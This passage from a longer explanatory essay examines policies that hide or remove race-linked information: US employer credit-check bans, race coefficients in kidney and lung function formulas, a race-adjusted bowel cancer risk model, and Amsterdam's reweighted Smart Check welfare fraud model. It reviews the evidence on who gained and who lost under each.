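| Estimate from the interview and credit report | 63.3 | 61.6 |

The employer hires both people if it sees their credit reports, but only the white applicant if it doesn't, even though the groups are equally able and the two interviews went equally well. A good credit report helps applicants most when employers find their strengths hard to recognise in other ways. Employers who know less about new workers also make more hiring mistakes, which could explain the increase in job losses.

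Clifford and Shoag also found that the bans hurt Black workers: unemployment among Black people of prime working age rose by 1 percentage point relative to the change for white people. Employment increased by 1.9 to 3.3% in neighbourhoods with average credit scores below 620, but neighbourhoods with averages of about 630 to 650 lost employment relative to other places. People in the second group had weak credit but still had better credit than some of their competitors, and the bans removed that advantage. Job advertisements in areas with low credit scores also became more likely to require a degree or previous experience.

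### Who found work sooner

*Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) studied the people the bans were most directly meant to help. It used a survey that recorded employment weekly and asked whether households had recently failed to meet all their essential expenses. Job-seekers in households that had failed to do so found work at a 28% higher rate after a ban, relative to similar people in states without one. The paper estimates that, as a result, they found a job about seven weeks sooner and earned an extra $3,700 on average.

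The details fit a real effect of the bans. The gains went only to people whose previous job was of a kind the ban covered, and their job-finding rate rose only after the ban began. Their new jobs also lasted longer. Friedberg and colleagues found no clear change for people without financial trouble, but couldn't rule out losses large enough to cancel the gains.

This result is compatible with harm to Black job-seekers as a whole, because people in financial trouble are a minority of every racial group. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 Black job-seekers are in financial trouble, and that without a ban, 60 of these 300 and 210 of the other 700 would find work in a given period. If a ban raises the number hired among those in financial trouble by 28%, to 77, but lowers the number among the others to 163, the total falls from 270 to 240, or from 27% to 24%. White people in financial trouble may also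 gain, and they don't face the same disadvantage from noisy interviews.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the split directly. The survey that Friedberg and colleagues used included few Black job-seekers in states with bans, so they could neither confirm nor reject Bartik and Nelson's finding. When they applied the same sampling rules as the Current Population Survey, their overall estimate moved closer to Bartik and Nelson's.

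An economic model by Corbae and Glover (2024) also suggests that the bans redistribute jobs. In the model, a ban helps less productive workers find jobs 13 days sooner on average, while more productive workers take 2 days longer. The ban also removes the poverty trap that worried legislators.

Cortés, Glover and Tasci (2018) found in *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans on Labor and Credit Markets* that job vacancies fell by 9.5 to 12.4% in the average county after a ban on employer credit checks, while vacancies in exempt occupations did not fall. Friedberg and colleagues note that studies of the bans agree on little or no change in overall employment, which is surprising given such a large fall in vacancies.

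*Bad Credit, No Problem?* raises the possibility that credit reports hardly affect hiring. It studies people whose old bankruptcies disappeared from their credit reports after a fixed number of years. Their credit scores rose and they borrowed more, but their employment and earnings didn't change. Friedberg and colleagues reply that employers care more about recent unpaid debts, which remained on many of these people's reports. A ban also hides everyone's report at once, so it can change how employers choose between applicants in ways that removing one person's bankruptcy can't.

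The evidence that credit-check bans harmed Black job-seekers is stronger than the evidence that ban-the-box laws reduced Black men's employment, because two studies, one by Clifford and Shoag and one by Bartik and Nelson, reached similar conclusions with different methods. But both studies rely on the same small set of states, which chose to pass bans during or soon after a deep recession, and no experiment with invented applicants supports their findings. The bans are most likely to hurt Black applicants with decent credit and to help people of any race who have recently struggled to pay their bills.

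### When hiding information helps

Blinding can help the group it is meant to help. Clifford and Shoag cite a study by Goldin and Rouse, which found that orchestras hired more women when they could not tell the sex of the musicians auditioning. An orchestra that hears a musician play behind a screen has good evidence of ability and doesn't know the musician's sex, so it can't fall back on group averages. An employer who loses access to criminal records has less evidence about each applicant but still knows, or can guess, their race.

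Giving employers more information can also help a group that does badly on average. Econofact's *The Effects of 'Ban the Box' on the Employment of Black Men* describes research in which employment of low-skilled Black men rose by 7 to 30% when employers could test workers for drugs. The tests let men who didn't use drugs prove it to employers who would otherwise have guessed from their race. A criminal-record check helps a Black man with a clean record in the same way, but it hurts one who has served a sentence and needs work.

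Lawmakers may decide that helping people with criminal records is worth some harm to others. In a policy brief, Agan and Starr suggest combining ban-the-box laws with better enforcement of rules against racial discrimination, or with larger tax credits for employers who hire people with records. A tax credit makes employers less reluctant to hire someone with a record, so they have less reason to guess who has one.

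## Removing race from medical formulas

Doctors have also turned to blinding by removing race from the formulas they use to interpret test results. A growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). *From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026) counts at least eight formulas that have dropped race since 2020. The kidney and lung formulas are especially informative because a single result from either can affect several decisions about the same patient.

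### The kidney formula

Doctors judge kidney function by how much fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring this directly is difficult, so laboratories estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a lower number means worse kidney function. Creatinine builds up when the kidneys fail, but people with more muscle also produce more of it.

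Researchers published the first widely used formula for estimating kidney function (eGFR) in 1999. They included race because Black participants in their study had higher creatinine than white participants whose kidneys worked equally well (Rungkitwattanakul, Evans and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*). They attributed the difference to greater muscle mass, which Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues call a misconception in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026). The formula raised every Black patient's eGFR by 21%. A 2009 replacement reduced the increase to 15.9%.

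Suppose a patient's blood test gives an eGFR of 18 without the coefficient. If the laboratory has recorded the patient as Black, the 2009 formula gives 18 × 1.159 = 20.9. In the United States, adults who aren't on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a donated kidney when their eGFR falls to 20. This patient therefore can't start yet, but could if the laboratory had recorded them as white. If the eGFR without the coefficient falls by two points a year, the coefficient delays the start of the wait by about 16 months.

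In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to review the coefficient. Critics argued that race is a social category and a poor guide to muscle mass or ancestry, and that the coefficient delayed care for Black patients, who have unusually high rates of kidney failure. Some specialists thought that dropping it would be an unscientific concession to campaigners. In 2021 the task force recommended a new formula that does not use race.

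The new formula is not clearly more accurate for Black patients. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues report that the 2009 formula overestimated these patients' kidney function by 3.7 points on average, while the 2021 formula underestimates it by 3.6. Laboratories can reduce the average underestimate to 0.1 points by also measuring cystatin C, a protein whose level doesn't depend on muscle.

### Giving back waiting time

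The OPTN, the network that sets the rules for US organ transplants, banned race-based estimates in July 2022. From January 2023, it gave hospitals a year to find Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed and to backdate their waiting time. To qualify under OPTN guidance, a candidate needed a record showing an eGFR above 20 with the race coefficient and 20 or less without it. One candidate told Good Morning America that the start of her waiting time had moved from April 2019 to 2015.

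Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy's effect on 181,314 transplant candidates, 31% of them Black. By June 2025, HealthDay (2026) reports, 21,119 people had been credited with extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years. When the policy began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. The rate for everyone else rose by 0.6, which was not statistically significant. Both rates then declined at the same pace, so Black candidates kept their relative gain.

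The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the overall transplant rate rose during the study. This may explain why no loss appeared among other candidates, even though donated kidneys are scarce. Those candidates might have gained more without the policy. If the number of transplants had been fixed, the gain for Black candidates would have meant roughly 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for the others. The Inquirer also reports that 7,484 of the people with corrected waiting times received a kidney during the study, though some of them would have received one anyway.

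Many of the patients the policy was meant to help received no correction. Obayemi and colleagues studied its use at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where 274 Black patients on the waiting list were eligible. Of these, 109 received extra time, averaging 2.7 years and ranging from one month to 21 years. Another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. The rest had already had a transplant, left the list or died before the hospital dealt with their cases.

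Some of the 104 may never have had a result that qualified. Others probably had blood tests at clinics whose records the hospital couldn't see. People who first learn of their kidney disease when they need emergency dialysis may have no earlier results. The correction was therefore least available to patients with the poorest access to care. Obayemi and colleagues suggest that hospitals help patients find old results. Nationally, 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the year after the policy began, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus.

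### What a lower kidney estimate could cost

The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so doctors reduce the dose or choose another treatment when a patient's eGFR is low. If the new formula underestimates a Black patient's kidney function, the patient may get too little chemotherapy.

Casal and colleagues simulated this risk using the records of 340 Black patients who took part in early cancer drug trials between 1995 and 2010. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (Costa e Silva, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. Casal and colleagues applied the dosing rules for ten drugs with and without the race coefficient. Removing it increased the number of patients who would get a reduced dose or no treatment by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. For some drugs, the recommendation changed for up to 18% of patients. In a later simulation by the same group using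 the 2021 formula, Black patients' odds of being ineligible for the drug cisplatin rose by 48%, while other patients' odds fell by 27%.

No patient lost treatment in these simulations. The records contained no direct measurements of kidney function, so the researchers couldn't tell which formula gave the right dose. Too high a dose can be as dangerous as too low a dose. Costa e Silva and colleagues describe a patient with bladder cancer whose doctors used an older formula that overestimated his kidney function because he had lost muscle. He received 46% more of a chemotherapy drug than a direct measurement would have supported, and suffered serious side effects. They recommend direct measurement or a cystatin C test for Black patients whose eGFR is close to a cut-off.

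The effect on access to diabetes drugs looks small. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues applied both formulas to 300 Black patients at a diabetes clinic in Washington. Removing race raised the share who couldn't take metformin, the standard first treatment, from 8.02% to 8.36%, a difference of one person. In a simulation of 10,000 similar patients, 117 lost access to drugs that slow kidney disease. But most patients in the study had fairly healthy kidneys, and the change would affect more people at a clinic for advanced kidney disease. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations have nevertheless called for race-free estimates in decisions about medication.

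A lower estimate of kidney function could also lead a hospital to turn away a Black volunteer who could safely donate to a relative, because living donors need healthy kidneys. HCPLive (2026) reports no significant change in living-donor transplants for Black or other candidates after the waiting-time correction. This is weak reassurance, because the correction changed candidates' places in the queue, not the tests hospitals give donors.

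### The lung formula

A spirometer measures how much air a person can breathe out, and how fast. Doctors compare the result with a predicted value for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports* (Hughes, 2024) describes how, for many years, laboratories also reduced the prediction by 10 to 15% for patients of African or Asian ancestry.

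*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) traces race correction to Samuel Cartwright, a plantation doctor who used spirometer readings to argue that Black people were biologically suited to slavery. A 1974 study of asbestos workers found a 13% difference in lung function between Black and white workers, but did not properly account for their living conditions. Spirometer software later incorporated a modified version of that figure.

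The modern justification was that Black people without any known lung disease have lower readings on average, so a single standard might label healthy people as ill. But researchers never established why the readings differ. Pollution and poor nutrition in childhood can reduce lung function for life. If they affect one group more, its apparently healthy members will have lower readings on average, and a race-specific standard will treat the damage as normal. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society, the main US professional body for lung specialists, recommended race-neutral equations that use an average across groups.

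A man breathes out 2.8 litres in the first second of the test. The table uses invented predictions to show how his result could depend on the equation.

| Equation | Predicted value | His result |
|---|---|---|
| Race-specific, with the man recorded as Black | 3.4 litres | 82% of predicted |
| Race-neutral | 3.7 litres | 76% of predicted |
| Race-specific, with the man recorded as white | 4.0 litres | 70% of predicted |

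Doctors often treat 80% as the bottom of the normal range, so the man counts as healthy under the first equation and impaired under the other two. Harvard Public Health's *Researchers tried to fix a racist lung test. It got complicated* describes a real case in San Francisco. A worker seeking a disability assessment had severe symptoms but normal results. After he told his doctors that one of his parents was white, they changed his recorded race from Black to white, and the same test showed significant disability.

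### Disability pay, jobs and surgery

*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* compares race-specific and race-neutral equations using lung function tests from 8,431 people. Switching to the race-neutral equations raised the share of Black patients classified as having restrictive impairment, in which the lungs hold too little air, from 26.8% to 37.5%. The share of white patients with this classification fell from 22.6% to 18.0%.

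James Diao and colleagues (2024) estimated that removing race could change how the breathing of 12.5 million people in the United States is classified. About 750,000 Black adults could become ineligible for firefighting, while more than a million white adults could become eligible. Annual disability payments to Black veterans could rise by 17%, or $1.1 billion, and payments to white veterans could fall by about 1%, or $0.5 billion.

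These projections assume that everyone takes the test and that institutions follow its results. Diao told Harvard Public Health that most people will never take one, and that many of those who would fail the firefighting standard don't want to be firefighters. The University of Colorado switched to a similar equation in 2022, and a lung specialist there reported no dramatic changes for patients. A review of about 250 patients found little difference in who was eligible for a transplant.

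The most serious worry concerns lung cancer surgery, which often removes part of the lung. Surgeons use breathing tests to judge whether a patient could manage with what remains. Bonner and colleagues (2023) gave American surgeons hypothetical cases with results from each kind of equation. Horsfall and colleagues report that the share of Black patients the surgeons would refer for surgery fell from 79% to 53% with the race-neutral results.

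The surgeons' answers are evidence about how they interpret a number, but they were not treating real patients. Hospitals usually also have scans and other tests, and at Colorado a panel of specialists makes the decision. It is also unclear how many of the lost operations would have helped. Surgery gives patients with lung cancer a better chance of survival, but it can leave someone with weak lungs unable to breathe properly.

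The study alarmed the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest health system and had already eliminated racial differences in lung cancer treatment. The VA paused the new equations in January 2024, after about 30% of its facilities had adopted them. VA officials explain in *Reply to* (List, Au and colleagues, 2024) that they want evidence about patients' outcomes before going further. Sporn, Conner and colleagues, who work at a VA hospital in Chicago, oppose the delay in *The Time for Race-Neutral Pulmonary Function Norms is Now* (2024).

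Other hospitals have been slow to change too. Vyas and Levy describe a 2026 survey of 66 clinicians by Brems and colleagues, in which about half said their laboratories had adopted the new equations. Only 29% of those invited responded. Most respondents worked at academic hospitals, which tend to follow new guidelines sooner, so the national share may be lower. While 64% of respondents supported the change, only half correctly answered two questions about how it would affect results. None mentioned surgery or disability pay as a disadvantage. They worried more about whether the new results were accurate.

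### Whether the new lung results are right

Accuracy is harder to check for lungs than for kidneys because there is no definitive measure of healthy lung function to compare the equations with, so researchers look at what happens to patients later. Diao and colleagues found that equations with and without race predicted symptoms, hospital stays and deaths about equally well. At the usual cut-off, the race-neutral equations identified more of the Black patients who had these problems, but also flagged more of those who didn't.

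In *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined whether newly reclassified patients get worse faster. They used records from 24,662 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, 988 of them Black. The table shows the average yearly decline in the two main breathing measurements for Black patients.

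| Classification, old equation to new | Air breathed out in the first second | Total air breathed out |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to normal | 1.59% | 1.16% |
| Normal to abnormal | 2.06% | 1.08% |

On the first measurement, the reclassified patients declined faster than those who stayed normal, which fits the idea that the old equation missed real disease. But only 110 Black patients were reclassified on that measurement, and the difference was not statistically significant. The second measurement showed no such pattern. Vyas and Levy later cited the study as evidence that reclassified patients have "accelerated lung function decline", a stronger claim than these figures support.

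Survival data are better evidence for the new equations. *Race-specific spirometry equations may overestimate asthma control in Black children and adolescents* cites a national study in which Black people had lower survival than white people with the same race-adjusted lung function, so the race-adjusted score was badly calibrated as a predictor of death. The difference in survival doesn't prove that the Black participants had diseased lungs, because poverty and worse medical care could also explain part of it.

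### One number, many decisions

A lower test result can help a patient in one decision and hurt them in another. In the kidney example, the same cut-off applies to the waiting list and to SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that protect the kidneys and that doctors can start if a patient's eGFR is at least 20 (Shrestha, Haq and colleagues, 2024, *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*). Removing the race coefficient lowers the patient's eGFR from 20.9 to 18, so they can now join the waiting list but can no longer start the drug.

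| Decision | Effect of a lower result | Evidence after race was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney transplant | Earlier place in the queue | Observed: Black candidates' transplant rate rose |
| Chemotherapy | Smaller dose or no treatment | Simulated on old trial records |
| Diabetes drugs | Loss of some drugs | Simulated, with small effects |
| Disability pay | Higher payments | Projected from national survey data |
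| Firefighting jobs | More rejections | Projected from national survey data |
| Lung cancer surgery | Fewer referrals | Surgeons' answers about hypothetical patients |

The benefit in the first row is the only effect in the table that researchers have measured in actual patients. The harms could still be real, and hospitals might not notice them for years, because little is recorded when a patient never gets an operation.

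No single formula favours Black patients for every decision. List and colleagues point out that under the new lung equations, a Black veteran could receive more disability pay but also be less likely to survive cancer. A hospital could use whichever formula gives the patient the better outcome for each decision, but it would then be classifying the same lungs as healthy for one decision and diseased for another.

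A better approach is to make the measurement as accurate as possible and then set the cut-off for each decision separately, since the harm of refusing someone cancer surgery is very different from the harm of refusing them a job. Many existing cut-offs date from when race was part of the calculation. Sanja Stanojevic, who co-chairs the group that developed the new lung equations, told Harvard Public Health that institutions need to change these rules along with the equations and give more weight to how patients feel and function.

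### When race makes up for poor records

Including race can also improve a formula when hospitals keep worse records for some groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson studied this in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024), using data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. The researchers used facts such as age, lifestyle and whether a close relative had had bowel cancer to predict who would develop it within ten years.

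Black participants reported a family history of bowel cancer less often than white participants (5.9%, compared with 8.4%), although they developed the disease slightly more often. They were also more likely to say they didn't know their family history. The lack of a reported family history is therefore less reassuring for a Black patient, because a relative may have had cancer without the patient knowing.

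A race-blind model has to give family history the same weight for everyone. In Zink and colleagues' study, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 26% in the race-blind model. When the model could use race, the increase was 80% for white participants and 2% for Black participants. Among people with no known family history, Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer than white participants.

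The race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk, much as the race-blind diabetes model did for Asian Americans. If a clinic offered screening to the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 66% of those it chose would be Black under the race-blind model and 74% under the model with race. Zink and colleagues did not observe actual screening. Including race mainly improved the model's calibration and barely improved its ability to rank patients by risk.

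Missing records probably don't explain the whole result. If some Black patients don't know about a relative's cancer, a blank family history is less informative, but a reported case should still be a strong sign of risk. In this study, reported cases barely predicted cancer among Black participants, which suggests that some reports were wrong or that other causes of cancer mattered more. Zink and colleagues checked several other explanations, including income, education and health insurance, and the difference remained.

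Zink and colleagues use race to allow for a known weakness in the data, whereas the kidney researchers explained a difference in creatinine by assuming that Black people have more muscle. Zink and colleagues warn that their approach can fail if the outcome is biased, for instance if a model predicts medical spending instead of illness. Race is also a crude correction, since it lowers the weight of family history even for a Black patient who knows exactly which relatives had cancer. A clinic that helped all its patients establish their family history would have less need for this correction.

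## Two deployed systems adjusted for fairness

The medical formulas in the previous section included race until doctors removed it. Amsterdam's welfare department left protected traits out of its model, Smart Check, but still found unequal errors and adjusted the model to reduce them. Outsiders have examined Smart Check's results in both tests and live use, which is rare for a corrected system. Google also tuned its Gemini image generator for fairness, so that it would show a wider range of people. That adjustment failed in a different way and caused a different kind of harm.

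### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to the city's investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home, and the investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

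The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find real problems in a larger share of investigations, and avoid another scandal like the one in the national childcare benefits system. Officials there had used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021.

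*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes the city's model, Smart Check. The model scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Staff could see how much each feature contributed to a score. The city had already tried a broad form of blinding by excluding protected traits such as sex and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity.

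The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been worth investigating. The city admitted that staff could interpret this label in different ways. If staff had been quicker to find fault with migrants, the model would learn to do the same. The past cases also differed from ordinary applications, because staff had labelled more than half of them worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

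A city that has checked only the people it suspected doesn't know how many problems it missed among everyone else. Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, that such data can't give reliable false positive or false negative rates without further assumptions. Checking a random sample would help, but some of the Dutch data professionals Weerts interviewed find this hard to justify, partly because inspectors see little point in checking people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong.

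Amsterdam ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff reinvestigated the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city learned which flags were wrong, but not which problems the model had missed.

### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city judged fairness by the false positive share, the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags divided by the group's size. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so the burden should be equal across groups. It also considered the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, but decided this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

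The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) gives similar advice. Its decision tree directs officials to measures of false positives when a flag can hurt people. The handbook also notes that the false positive share has a practical advantage, because officials can calculate it from the number of wrong flags and the size of the group, without knowing how many problems the model missed.

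Earlier in the same tree, officials who don't trust the labels are directed to counterfactual fairness instead. Amsterdam had good reason to doubt its labels, but counterfactual fairness would have required a causal model of how nationality affects a welfare application, which would have been hard to build and even harder to defend.

### What the first model did

The table compares the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality, as Lighthouse Reports published them.

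| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, out of the whole group) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged, out of those flagged) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The base rates explain most of this disagreement, and the table contains enough information to work them out. The false positive share and the false positive rate count the same people but divide by different totals, so

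false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

For non-Dutch applicants, 17.68 / 43.88 = 0.40, so 40% of the applications were not worth investigating and the base rate was about 60%. For Dutch applicants, 13.70 / 25.86 = 0.53, so the base rate was about 47%. When more of a group's applications have real problems, a model that uses the same cut-off for everyone tends to flag more of that group, and more of those flags are right.

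The formula also shows a weakness in the city's choice of measure. Suppose the city had reduced the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.70%, to match the Dutch figure. The model would then have been fair by the city's measure, but the false positive rate would have been 13.70 / 40.3, or 34%, for non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. Among people whose applications had no problems, non-Dutch applicants would still have been about a third more likely to be flagged. The city's measure misses this difference because it divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did have problems.

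This matters less when problems are rare. If 10% of one group's applications and 5% of another's were worth investigating, and false positives made up the same share of all applications in each group, the groups' false positive rates would differ by only about 6%.

Base rates of 60% and 47% are also far too high for ordinary applications. They resemble the rates among applicants whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate. The city's review of its caseworkers' decisions found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, and women more often than men. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker evidence, fewer of those investigations would have found a problem, and the records would make Dutch applicants look safer relative to non-Dutch applicants than they were. Part of the gap between 60% and 47% may therefore come from how caseworkers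 chose whom to investigate. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it shows how bias against one group in the old process can turn into bias against the other in a model.

The first model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The development team knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias.

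### The correction

The team reweighted the training data. Among applications that had been worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from Western applicants and less to those from non-Western applicants. They did the reverse for the rest.

Developers usually set the weights so that both groups appear to have the same base rate. Suppose the data contain 100 applications from each group, and 60 of the non-Western ones but only 40 of the Western ones were worth investigating. The developer counts each of the 60 as 0.83 of an application and each of the 40 as 1.25, so that both groups contribute 50. The other 40 non-Western applications count as 1.25 each, and the other 60 Western ones as 0.83. Both groups now appear to have a base rate of 50%, and the model is less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs of trouble.

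In tests, the correction nearly equalized the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as the city wanted. The model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

But equalising base rates in the training data pushes a model towards demographic parity, and the city had chosen a different measure. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), which tests the technique in simulations, concludes that it may work well when both groups should have the same chance of a positive prediction, and when bias has produced too many positives in one group and too few in the other. Amsterdam's case fit these conditions poorly. The city never said it wanted equal flagging rates, and it had no evidence that staff investigated too few Western applicants. Its figures suggested that caseworkers were already too quick to flag Dutch people.

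The same simulations indicate that reweighting does the most harm to small groups with high base rates, and that neither parity measures nor overall accuracy reveals this harm. In a welfare office, the system would miss more of such a group's real problems. This can hurt people in the group, because someone who receives money by mistake may have to pay it back later. The city expected Smart Check to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection by catching mistakes early.

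The model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and reweighting widened the gap. The city didn't notice because its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned about side effects of this kind. Even if the model treated migrants fairly overall, it might be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Testing every such combination takes a lot of data. Splitting applicants in two by each of sex, nationality, age and parenthood produces 16 groups. Smart Check's live pilot processed nearly 1,600 applications, or about 100 per group. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of people, each group would contain about ten wrong flags, too few to tell a real difference from chance.

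### The live pilot

The city used the corrected model on real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The table compares the three sets of results.

| | First model, in tests | Corrected model, in tests | Corrected model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch people more | About equal | Wrongly flagged Dutch people more |
| Sex | Wrongly flagged men more | Wrongly flagged men more | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men |
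| Parenthood | Wrongly flagged parents more | Gap widened | Wrongly flagged parents more |

The city had hoped for fewer investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found that they increased, and that they were about as likely to uncover a problem as when caseworkers did the screening.

The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account on its research website. It says that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. If investigations rose and their success rate stayed the same, false positives must have risen too, so the two accounts can't both be right about the same comparison. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so any comparison with the old method had to use results from another period. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing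 individual records, so Lighthouse Reports relied on the city to run its tests. The city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

The city's caution about bias is reasonable given the size of the pilot. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Women would be wrongly flagged 22% more often, but the difference would be about 18 people, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. With more wrong flags, the same percentage gap would be stronger evidence of bias.

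### What the correction caused

The first two columns of the table come from tests in which the main change was the weights, so the reweighting probably caused the differences between them, including the better balance between nationalities and the worse results for parents. Between the second and third columns, the model stayed the same but the applicants changed. Reweighting alone can't explain the reversal for women, because the corrected model was still harder on men in tests.

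The cut-off probably caused the rise in investigations. A model trained on data in which half the cases have problems will give scores that are too high when problems are rare. If everything else about the applicants stayed the same but only 7% had problems, someone with a score of 0.56 would have a true risk of about 9%. To flag only people whose true risk was above 56%, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

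A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of wrong flags, but the gap between groups might have grown, shrunk or changed direction, depending on how many people in each group scored between the old cut-off and the new one.

The reversal for nationality may have had several causes. The developers chose the weights to offset a large difference between Western and non-Western applicants in the training data. If the difference was smaller among ordinary applicants, the same weights would have overcorrected and made the model flag too many Western applicants, including Dutch ones. But the pilot's errors also resembled those of the caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often before the city corrected anything. Perhaps Dutch people and women among the ordinary applicants had problems with their applications less often, which would raise their false positive share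 under any screening method that flagged the groups at similar rates.

Running the first model on the pilot applications would help distinguish between these explanations. The city would still know little about the people only the first model would have flagged, because most of them would not have been investigated.

Weerts identifies a more basic problem, which is that such methods close the gap in error rates without distinguishing between its possible causes. The model may predict poorly for one group, base rates may differ, or the labels may be wrong. Better data would help with poor predictions, while wrong labels have to be replaced. None of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed in the Dutch public and semi-public sector reported using bias-correction methods, and several were reluctant to use them.

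### Whether fixing one measure always worsens another

After the correction in Amsterdam, the gap in false positives shrank, but the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports calls this mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ, and says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

That goes further than the impossibility theorems, which allow a better model to narrow every gap. Suppose the city had found more informative data about applicants' finances, and the first model's results had changed as follows while the base rates stayed at 60% and 47%.

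| | Non-Dutch, before | Dutch, before | Gap (points) | Non-Dutch, after | Dutch, after | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 35.4% | 20.9% | 14.5 | 35.4% | 27.0% | 8.4 |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% | 4.0 | 15.0% | 12.0% | 3.0 |
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% | 18.5 | 50.4% | 39.0% | 11.4 |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% | 18.0 | 37.2% | 22.7% | 14.6 |
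| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% | 6.3 | 29.8% | 30.8% | 1.0 |

Every gap is smaller, and the model wrongly flags fewer people in both groups. The city might not have been able to find such data, but the theorems don't rule it out.

The claim is closer to the truth for corrections that add no information. If the city simply flags fewer non-Dutch applicants, it narrows three of the four gaps in the original results, since non-Dutch applicants did worse on those measures. But it will usually drop the weakest flags first, so an even larger share of the remaining flags will be right, and the gap in false discovery rates will widen. The harm to parents was not a mathematical consequence of correcting for nationality, and the city could have tested for it.

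### Who gained and who lost

There is no good evidence that the correction hurt the migrants it was meant to help. In tests it reduced the bias against them, and in the pilot the model wrongly flagged them less often than it did Dutch applicants. Migrants may still have been investigated more often than under the old process if investigations rose for everyone. The correction more likely hurt parents and some Dutch applicants.

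How much they lost is uncertain. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, an enforcement officer first checked whether each flagged application needed investigating. Some wrong flags may have ended there, while others may have led to weeks of worry and late payments.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be sure that the model didn't discriminate. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Stopping the pilot ended the model's mistakes, but applicants went back to caseworkers who, according to the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, one of the developers, told the journalists who investigated Smart Check that returning to the old process was also a decision, and that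 the old process had its own biases.

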